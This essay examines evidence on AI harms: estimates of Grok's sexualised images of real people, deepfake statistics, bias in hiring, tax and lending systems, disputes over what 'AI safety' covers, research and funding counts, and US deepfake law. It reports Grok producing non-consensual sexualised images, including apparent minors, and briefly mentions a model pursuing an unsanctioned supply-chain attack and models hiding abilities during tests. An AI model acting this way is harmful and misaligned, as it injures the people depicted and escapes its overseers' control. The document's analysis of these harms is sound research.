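The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated from 29 December to 8 January. Using automated tools and manual review (Digital Watch, *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*), it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Applying these proportions to an estimated total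 of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

A sample of 20,000 is large enough for the first estimate. The second is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the eleven days, and even the low end would be appalling. Any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

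AI Forensics, a European group that audits platforms, published its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), first. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January without filtering for content, and had a Google model describe each one. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A manual search for minors found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, under a third as many as the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in a sample of the same size. The two counts don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and use different definitions, but the gap suggests that the figure of 23,000 is sensitive to method.

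None of these three estimates measures consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any image of a person in swimwear, which would include an edit that a woman requested of her own holiday photograph. One woman could also appear in fifty images. The 3 million is therefore a number of sexualised pictures, and the number of victims must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. There is good indirect evidence that most requests were unwelcome, though. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, Bouchaud found, the person asking wasn't the author of the original post. (That covers all requests to Grok, including plain questions.)

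### The response, and what happened afterwards

The first admissions were posted on the Grok chatbot's own account. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post about "lapses in safeguards". On 3 January Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that those who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X and xAI didn't respond to the *New York Times*.

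By 9 January X had limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) objects that this monetised the feature instead of removing it. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public on 15 January.

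Governments responded unusually quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and it later opened a formal investigation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general did the same two days later. According to AI Forensics, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 12 January.

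The restrictions seem to have had a large effect on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is the most useful before-and-after comparison available because the same group measured roughly the same thing both times.

The abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues collected over 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person at a user's request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% if we leave out 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Four-fifths of the people depicted looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7% as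 private individuals, but their model was right only about half the time on this kind of classification.

| Who counted | Images and period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
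| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The 65% and 3% figures in the table don't establish a decline, because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition and have no data from before the restrictions. Their most interesting result may be that nine of the 839 users responsible for the confirmed cases accounted for a fifth of them. A platform could apparently prevent a good deal of this abuse by banning its most persistent abusers, although they could return with new accounts.

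### Are 96 to 98% of deepfakes pornographic?

Many papers and speeches say that 96% or 98% of deepfake videos are pornography. The 96% comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection. They counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% as non-consensual pornography. On the five most popular websites for deepfake pornography, everyone targeted was a woman, and 99% were entertainers. The 98% comes from a 2023 report by Security Hero, a consumer-security website, which counted 95,820 videos.

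Both figures are shares of videos that were publicly available online, many of them on dedicated pornography websites. They exclude still images, phone calls with cloned voices, and anything sent privately. They also exclude faked video calls, such as one from a company's finance director, because fraudsters don't upload them. The figures therefore miss much of the fraud and the fake nudes that teenagers share by phone, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

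A share of videos also doesn't show how many victims there are, because one person can appear in many videos. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, an average of about eleven per person. If members of a forum make a hundred videos of one singer, and a hundred boys each make one picture of a different classmate, the boys have a hundred times as many victims but add nothing to a count of videos.

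It also doesn't show what people encounter. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites a British study in which 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. In the ten-country survey, only 6.2% said they had ever viewed deepfake pornography of a celebrity, and 2.9% said they had viewed deepfake pornography of an ordinary person. The surveys covered different populations, and people presumably under-report watching pornography. Still, most of the deepfakes people see probably aren't pornographic.

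The figure does support the more modest conclusion that the people who made and published deepfake videos in 2019 were overwhelmingly making pornography of women. Most public worry about deepfakes at the time concerned elections.

### Is it more than half of generative AI use?

Qiwei and colleagues go further and write that sexual deepfakes likely account for more than half of the use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other media. This estimate is much too high, and none of the three sources they cite measures how people use generative AI. Bouchaud and the Center for Countering Digital Hate describe the images that one chatbot posted on one social network during about two weeks, and Security Hero counts videos on websites.

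The claim fails even for Grok on X. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the messages mentioning Grok in the last week of December asked for an image. If the share was close to a quarter, and 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such images made up about 13% of Grok's public use at nearly the worst moment in its history. In Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March, only 2.5% of conversations produced an image, and about one in 1,300 produced a confirmed sexual deepfake.

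The share is far smaller when users of other AI products are counted. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Even if a different person had made each of the 3 million Grok images, they would be fewer than one in 200 of those users. This comparison leaves out private use of nudify apps, but that use would have to be enormous for the claim to hold.

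The accurate claim is bad enough without the exaggeration. For about two weeks, roughly half or more of the images that a major company's chatbot posted publicly showed people in little clothing. They were mostly women, many of whom had not asked for such images.

### Algorithmic bias

Researchers can measure bias more directly than deepfake abuse, because they can submit the same application twice and change only the name. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five widely used language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The paper estimates that these differences would change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

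Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a different pattern in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. The models they tested, which match CVs to job descriptions, favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. The 85.1% figure is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference, and a preference can be significant but small. Black men do badly in both studies, but the results for women differ, so the direction of bias evidently depends on the model and the task.

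Both are simulations, and employers don't necessarily follow a model's ranking. But a small effect matters when one system screens many people. If the disadvantaged group submitted a million applications, a gap of 2 percentage points would mean 20,000 fewer job offers. The Workday lawsuit could therefore be informative if it uncovers records of what the software did to real applicants.

For public benefits, there is strong evidence from actual decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the US tax authority chooses whom to audit. The authority doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and places of residence. They found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid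 workers. In simulations, a system designed to recover the most unpaid tax did not select Black taxpayers at higher rates. The disparity came partly from what officials had asked the existing system to look for, such as wrongly claimed credits.

Lending shows why the harms of AI decisions should be compared with those of human decisions. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States paid over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. At online lenders that rely on algorithms, the gap was about the same as at traditional lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for another. AI therefore did not add most of that $450 million, and replacing the algorithms with loan officers might leave some borrowers worse off.

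### What a comparison would still need

To compare sexual deepfakes with biased hiring or other harms, a funder would want to know how many people each harms in a year. The deepfake surveys cover anything that has happened since age 18, so they combine recent incidents with ones from several years ago. The Grok studies count pictures rather than people. The hiring studies estimate an effect per application but don't report how many real applications the models are used to decide.

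The biggest gap is in severity. Take the 12 million adults from the ten-country survey and suppose that a third of them suffered damage to their mental health, as in image-based abuse generally. If that damage was on average as bad as losing one week of healthy life, the total is about 77,000 years. If it was as bad as losing a whole year, the total is 4 million years. The answer varies by a factor of about fifty because of a number that these surveys didn't measure. (A lost job offer or an unjustified tax audit would need converting to the same unit, which is no easier.)

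A comparison also needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Some of the men who made sexual deepfakes would otherwise have leaked real photographs or edited pictures by hand, and others would have done nothing. The lending study allows such an estimate because traditional lenders are still in business, but the deepfake surveys provide no equivalent comparison.

There is little evidence on how much of this harm another year of work would prevent. The closest is the fall in Grok's output during January, which suggests that a company can cut this abuse sharply within two weeks once it decides to. But it is unclear how many users moved to Grok's app and website, where outsiders couldn't count the images.

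## What "AI safety" should cover

Suppose a foundation that funds "AI safety" receives an application to test which safeguards stop image generators from making sexual deepfakes. The foundation has to decide whether this work qualifies before comparing it with research on loss of control. If it takes "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, it will reject the application without asking how much good the work would do, whereas if it takes the term to mean preventing harm from AI, it will weigh the application against all the others.

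The definition of AI safety also affects what government bodies work on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its remit determines which harms they study.

### The case for a narrow meaning

Albergotti (2024) collected the main arguments for a narrow definition of AI safety in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, a column for the news site Semafor. At the time, the US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

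Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to lend fairly should have different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also asked for precision: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

The difference in methods supports giving each problem its own name, as Aguirre wanted, but not limiting "AI safety" to catastrophic risks. A researcher checks whether a bank's software lends fairly by comparing borrowers with similar finances, a skill that is little help in finding out whether a model hides its abilities during a test. But knowing how to detect a deceptive model is also little help in judging whether its advice would let a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the narrow meaning of "AI safety" covers both problems.

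Albergotti's own argument is that a broad definition of AI safety creates too much work for one field. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects American workers from physical harm. Albergotti asks us to imagine it also preventing discrimination, retraining people who lose their jobs, checking every product and cutting carbon emissions. No single agency could manage all that. The comparison is a good one, but OSHA can ignore discrimination only because another agency deals with it. Similarly, a narrow definition of AI safety is harmless only if others have the responsibility and the means to handle what it leaves out.

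Someone who had attended a panel of the White House's AI advisory committee that week made the political argument. They feared that if AI safety included content moderation, conservatives would come to see all of it as "woke AI", including work that neither party opposed, such as efforts against biological weapons. The fear was topical because Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black.

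Yudkowsky went further and guessed that researchers on AI bias were widening the term in order to kill efforts against extinction. That was only a guess about motives, and it doesn't fit the philosophers who have since made the most careful case for a broad meaning, because they keep work on extinction inside it. (Whether the wider meaning has actually cost frontier work money or influence is a separate question.)

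### Which meaning came first

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the broad meaning of "AI safety" is the original one. In Nelson's account, academics and the "trust and safety" teams of technology companies first defined what makes an algorithmic system safe, and they always considered a wide range of harms. Britain's institute then tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future AI.

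Albergotti's column gives the opposite history, in which a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias considered their work a separate field. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, likewise trace the field to discussions of superintelligence in the mid-2000s. The strongest evidence is a concession by Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who favor the broad meaning in *What Is AI Safety?* but accept that the meaning centered on catastrophe is as old as the phrase.

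Nelson is probably right that people were already studying dangerous and unfair software, but they don't seem to have called that work "AI safety". In any case, the fact that one meaning of the term is older is a poor reason to organise a budget around it.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception covers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

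1. We should give a field the definition that best serves our purposes.
2. A definition of AI safety has two purposes: to explain what unites the research that people already count as AI safety, and to help reduce harm from AI.
3. The Safety Conception explains the unity better. Most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces bomb-making instructions, which is that its training text contained both.
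4. The Safety Conception also reduces harm better. A community that follows it chooses projects by how much harm they should prevent. A community that follows the Catastrophic Conception discards some projects before asking that question.
5. We should therefore adopt the Safety Conception.

They therefore conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that research on bias and research on catastrophe should appear at the same conferences, and that funders should consider applicants who never mention catastrophic risk.

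Step 3 is persuasive, but "harm" covers less than one might expect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves exclude much work on legitimate power and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Helping a deepfake victim win compensation may therefore not count as AI safety, even in the broad sense. If Benn is right that making a sexual deepfake wrongs a woman even when it never harms her, part of that wrong also falls outside the definition.

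Step 4 is weaker, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini build its conclusion into the comparison by stipulating that the community following the Safety Conception funds whatever prevents the most harm. Such a community can't do worse by choosing from a longer list of projects. But a real institute that adopts a broad definition may still choose badly, funding whatever is in the headlines or easiest to measure.

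The comparison also leaves out everyone who works on AI harms elsewhere. Suppose a country has 60 researchers in an institute for catastrophic risk and 40 in one for present harms. If that is the best split, merging the institutes gains nothing. If the best split is 80 and 20, or 20 and 80, a merger could help if the new director knows which is right, but the director can't learn that from the broad definition.

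### Does the broad definition rank anything?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their definition of AI safety, the Safety Conception, would give catastrophic risk lower priority. They reply that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. A community that follows the Safety Conception will still put work against catastrophe first if that work prevents more harm than other work.

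That reply is correct, so the definition is neutral on the question that divides the two camps. Someone who accepts all five steps could assign every available researcher to loss of control or none, depending on whether they think AI has a one in ten or a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work against catastrophe will turn out to have no more merit than other work, but nothing in the argument supports that suspicion.

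The definition of AI safety affects who has to justify their work. Under the Catastrophic Conception, an applicant who wants to test image generators is not considered. Under the Safety Conception, that applicant and one who studies deceptive models both have to show how much harm their work would prevent.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give a reason to expect work on present harms to do well in such a contest. Technical work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, while work aimed at future systems also depends on the assumption that its lessons will carry over. This point is somewhat weaker now than when they wrote, because researchers can study some of the behaviour behind loss of control in existing systems. In October 2026, for example, AISI published an inquiry into why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through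 software it relies on).

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, warns that unifying the two fields from the top down could lead to academic gatekeeping. One interviewee said of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". If that is typical, a merger might give the better-funded side control of the agenda, the opposite of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the more modest suggestion that the two fields work together on particular problems they share, without having to become one community or hold one set of values.

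### What safety engineering already covers

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives a different argument for defining AI safety broadly. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine developed ways to make dangerous technology safer, such as building in backups, monitoring continuously, and revising the rules as evidence comes in. Kasirzadeh thinks AI safety should continue that tradition rather than be a field about extinction.

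*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. Very few papers dealt with extinction. About two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a concrete fix.

The review's search method made a broad result likely. It looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics. The review also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

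The review has a bigger limitation when applied to deepfakes. Its eight types are mostly ways for a system to fail or for an attacker to make it fail. None of them describes a customer who uses a working product to abuse someone else, such as a student who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph. Engineering can still help here. Kasirzadeh proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, which could record that a new image-editing feature had started producing nudes of strangers.

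Unlike the Safety Conception, Kasirzadeh's proposal ranks risks. It would put those we can already measure and reduce in the foreground while keeping unlikely catastrophes "on the radar". The reasons are mostly about good government. Lawmakers can write rules for failures they can observe, and people who will never agree on the chance of extinction can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. These are good reasons to pass the easier laws without waiting to settle the argument about extinction. But they don't show that the measurable harms are larger, or that the next year of research should go to them.

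### How Britain redrew its institute's remit

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it dropped bias from its remit and added AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the government's press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". But according to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, had named "social harms like bias and misinformation" among its subjects.

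Taken literally, the new word, "security", would have excluded much more than bias. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a line where static might garble it. As a safety measure, she adds a checksum, a number computed from the text, so that Bob can detect accidental changes. An enemy could alter the message and recompute the checksum, so Alice also needs a secret key, which is a security measure. Under this distinction, bias is a safety problem because nobody intends it, and so is an AI system that escapes control through a flaw in its training.

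The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised this worry on the day of the announcement. It said the new scope covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe.

That fear has not come true. Kyle told the Commons science committee ten days later that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute has kept working on such risks. Its posts from 2026 cover alignment failures, sabotage of safety research, and whether people will be able to keep overseeing AI systems. The list of excluded topics changed the institute's work more than the word "security" did.

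### Why bias went and child abuse imagery stayed

Ministers gave no single principle for the new boundary. The table applies four possible principles to four harms, and its last row gives the institute's public position.

| Possible principle | Bias | AI-made child abuse imagery | Loss of control | Sexual deepfakes of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal is responsible | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes |
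| People agree on what counts as the harm | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Harm is severe and widespread | Widespread, severity varies | Yes | Potentially extreme | Widespread, severity poorly measured |
| The work needs a government body | Seldom | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| In the institute's remit? | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |

Whether a criminal is involved distinguishes child abuse imagery from bias, but it doesn't explain the rest of AISI's remit. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also includes overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, neither of which involves a criminal.

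Political agreement explains the exclusion better. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described the excluded subject as "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Anyone who tests hiring software has to decide when unequal results are unfair, and voters disagree about that, though not about sexual images of children. An institute that needs the trust of successive governments has some reason to avoid judging bias, much as the attendee in Washington had argued. But that is a reason to give the work to someone else, and it doesn't change how many people biased software harms, or how badly.

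In its research agenda, the institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver.

The last of these best justifies the boundary. British law bans making sexual images of children for any purpose, so a developer can't simply test whether a model will produce them. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI describes helping to shape a law that lets authorised organisations run such tests, and working with the Home Office on the conditions. A university couldn't do that alone, whereas the academics who sent hundreds of thousands of CVs through language models needed no help from the state. On this principle, leaving bias to others is a sensible division of labour and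 doesn't imply that bias matters less.

### Where sexual deepfakes of adults fall

Sexual deepfakes of adults meet most of the tests that child abuse imagery meets. A criminal is responsible for them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) confirmed that sharing them was already an offence and promised to bring an offence of creating them into force urgently. Few politicians defend them. The case for having a government body do the testing is weaker than for images of children, because a tester could use photographs of consenting volunteers. Ministers nevertheless included both in the testing law. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that authorised organisations will also be able to check models for protections against non-consensual intimate images.

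The institute's own pages don't group them together. Its account of the testing work discusses only children. Of its posts up to late October 2026, one is about child abuse imagery, and none has a title about bias or sexual deepfakes of adults. The closest match is a plan in AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* to test consumer apps that edit and generate content, which could include nudify apps.

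The institute may do more than it publishes, since it says it can't disclose the full scope of its research. After the Grok scandal, a text before the Commons on 3 February 2026 said it was unclear whether the institute had assessed the risk of such images (TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2026). A week later Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, replied to a similar question that the institute regularly tests models from leading companies, but that the government gives no running commentary on which ones. The public therefore can't tell whether anyone in government checked Grok before it generated images of people undressed on X.

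The police can investigate offenders, and Ofcom enforces the law on platforms, but the text before the Commons described Ofcom's intervention as "swift, but reactive". No public body has a clear remit to test models for this abuse before their release.

Bias has a similar problem. Kyle justified excluding it from the institute's remit by saying the science department would handle it, but the government broke up that department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office and online safety to the culture department, but doesn't mention bias or the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the scheme Kyle had pointed the committee to. Some office may have inherited the work, but if none did, the institute's narrow remit leaves a gap in the government's work on bias.

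### What a definition settles

The definition of AI safety determines which applications a funder reads, which experts a parliamentary committee invites, and whom the public can blame when nobody has tested a product. A foundation that can fund anything has good reason to define the term broadly, since it loses nothing by reading one more application. A specialised institute can reasonably define it narrowly, as long as its government says who deals with each harm it leaves out.

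Defining AI safety broadly or narrowly does not determine how much funding each harm should get. A funder with a broad definition may still spend its whole budget on loss of control, and a government with a narrow safety institute may spend ten times as much on deepfakes through the police.

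## How much research, money and law each harm receives

People on both sides of the dispute say their own problem is the neglected one. Both can be right, because a problem may have many laws and few researchers, or the reverse. Sexual deepfakes are neglected in technical research but not in legislation.

### Research on defences against deepfakes

Qiwei and colleagues measured how much of the technical research on deepfakes deals with sexual deepfakes. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2025 that combined a word for a defence, such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", with a word such as "deepfake", "fake image" or "diffusion" (the technique behind most recent image generators). They then narrowed the results in three steps.

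| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 965 |
| Keep papers from six leading conferences, preprints, and papers from elsewhere with more than 80 citations | 379 |
| Keep the 100 most cited, then remove unrelated work (such as detecting tumours or cracks in steel) and one retracted paper | 39 |

Researchers read 39 papers for any reference to sexual deepfakes, looking especially for terms such as "revenge porn", "nudity" and "undress". They found that 34 never mention the subject and treat deepfakes purely as a matter of misinformation, fraud or technical traces. The other five mention it in passing, for example in the introduction, and then propose a general-purpose method rather than a defence designed for sexual deepfakes.

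Thirteen of the 39 papers on their list come from the six leading conferences, and none of those thirteen mentions sexual imagery. The five papers on the list that mention it appeared in less prestigious journals, at a smaller conference or as a preprint.

The search probably missed some relevant work, because its terms for defences mostly describe ways of telling fake images from real ones. Someone who wants to protect a woman from sexual deepfakes may prefer to stop the image from being made. Qiwei and colleagues cite research on prevention, including invisible changes to photographs that disrupt AI editing, and methods that stop a model from producing nudity. One paper they cite, on keeping a model from learning a particular person's face, appeared in 2023 at one of the six conferences but isn't among the 39. The finding of zero therefore applies to detection and watermarking, and the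 figure for prevention would be higher.

The citation filter favours older papers. Qiwei and colleagues counted citations in January 2026, and only four of the 39 papers are from 2025, when nudify apps were already a well-known problem. The filter also disadvantages fields that study the abuse directly. For example, a study of how teachers deal with pupils who make sexual deepfakes appeared at a conference on human–computer interaction, so it needed more than 80 citations within a year to pass.

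The evidence also has smaller problems. Google Scholar displays at most about 1,000 results per search, so the list may have stopped at 965 even if more papers exist. At least one of the 39 papers seems to be included by mistake, since its title is about recognizing three-dimensional shapes. Because 39 is a small number, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about one in thirteen, even if the papers were a random sample.

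Still, the main result is hard to explain away. Hardly any of these papers, which are the most cited in the field, mention pornography, even though most deepfake videos online have been pornographic. A detector can recognise a fake sex video even if its designers never considered pornography, but it can't check whether the people shown consented.

Qiwei and colleagues write that researchers avoid the subject because they worry that they won't be able to publish the work, universities may not support it, and reviewers may be uncomfortable with it. Abusers, however, do use academic work. Qiwei and colleagues cite a study of a large deepfake forum whose members shared software that referred to 43 academic papers.

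### Counts of safety and ethics papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the most recent count of AI safety and AI ethics research, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of that growth came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of each year's papers because the conferences were also growing.

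Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the margin of 69 is too small to rely on. When a second model repeated part of the classification, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper was concerned enough with safety or ethics to count, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The lead is much clearer at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where Silva counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Over all six years, however, there were nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers (4,226 against 2,182).

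Roytburg and Miller found a more even split, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords and 2,959 matching only ethics keywords. This is partly because their definition of safety includes ordinary robustness (whether a system copes with unusual data), while Silva's is limited to highly capable systems. By either count, AI ethics is not a small field that safety research has crowded out.

The totals hide large differences between subjects. Silva gave each paper one main topic, and some of the results are in this table.

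| Main topic | Field | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 761 |
| Copyright, consent and the origin of content | Ethics | 190 |
| Misinformation and public discourse | Ethics | 187 |
| Safeguards | Safety | 124 |
| Scheming and deception by AI | Safety | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 11 |
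| Control (limiting what an uncooperative model can do) | Safety | 2 |
| Biological risk | Safety | 1 |

Academic researchers clearly don't neglect bias. It accounts for 42% of the ethics papers and is the subject of more papers than interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and scheming combined. Sexual deepfakes don't have their own category, so papers about them could fall under consent, misinformation, privacy or safeguards, along with papers on many other subjects.

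The bottom four rows support the claim that frontier risk is neglected. Together they contain 28 papers, or 1.3% of all safety research in the sample. But this understates the effort, because Silva's method counts a paper on interpretability as interpretability even if its purpose is to catch a deceptive model. The sample also excludes company reports and online forums, where much of the work on scheming and control appears. Silva describes AI safety as a community that grew up mainly outside universities.

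Silva also found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is partly due to the definition, which excludes papers that mention only catastrophic risk. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore be recorded as not mentioning harm to people. The figures for methods are more informative. About 1% of safety papers study people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.8% of safety papers use evidence from systems in use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Research on sexual deepfakes needs both methods, because researchers have to find out how abusers use the products and what helps the victims.

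A problem could also go unstudied because it falls between two research communities that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps of co-authorship. If the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random, 21.5% would be, so the two groups are modestly separated.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. However, the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are assigned at random. Most of that dependence therefore comes from how co-authorship works in general, with a few people writing with many others, and is little evidence of a rift between safety and ethics.

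### Money

It is harder to compare funding, because the published totals cover different things. Three of the larger ones are:

- Britain's AI Security Institute spends its £66 million a year of public money on criminal misuse as well as frontier risk.
- In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety. This was one programme of one funder. It excludes policy work and whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams.
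- In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, but it also covers education, culture, work and democracy, so only part of it can go to bias or abuse.

These figures make it implausible that either side has almost no money, but they don't show which side has more, and adding them up would be meaningless. The announcements are also more than a year old, and budgets in this field change quickly.

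Ordinary science budgets also pay for some of the work. For example, the US National Science Foundation funded the study by Qiwei and colleagues, and a total for "AI safety" or "AI ethics" spending would not include that grant.

Spending on services for victims doesn't fit into any of these totals. A helpline that gets intimate images taken down handles both real and fake ones, and a police unit may investigate a stalker who used both, so even complete accounts wouldn't show how much of that spending was due to AI. This matters less to a funder than it seems, because a helpline can use an extra £100,000 to help callers with either kind of image.

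### What the American law on sexual deepfakes does

Legislators have given sexual deepfakes much more attention than engineers have. The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries". The maximum sentence for publishing them is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

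The Act also requires platforms to let people report such images and to remove a reported image within 48 hours, along with known identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this duty covers most websites, apps and online services where users post content. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has enforced it since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Platforms can be fined up to $53,088 per violation.

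The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he had made more than 700 illicit images with dozens of AI services. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. His sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for making a sexual deepfake, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and had threatened his victims with violence. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

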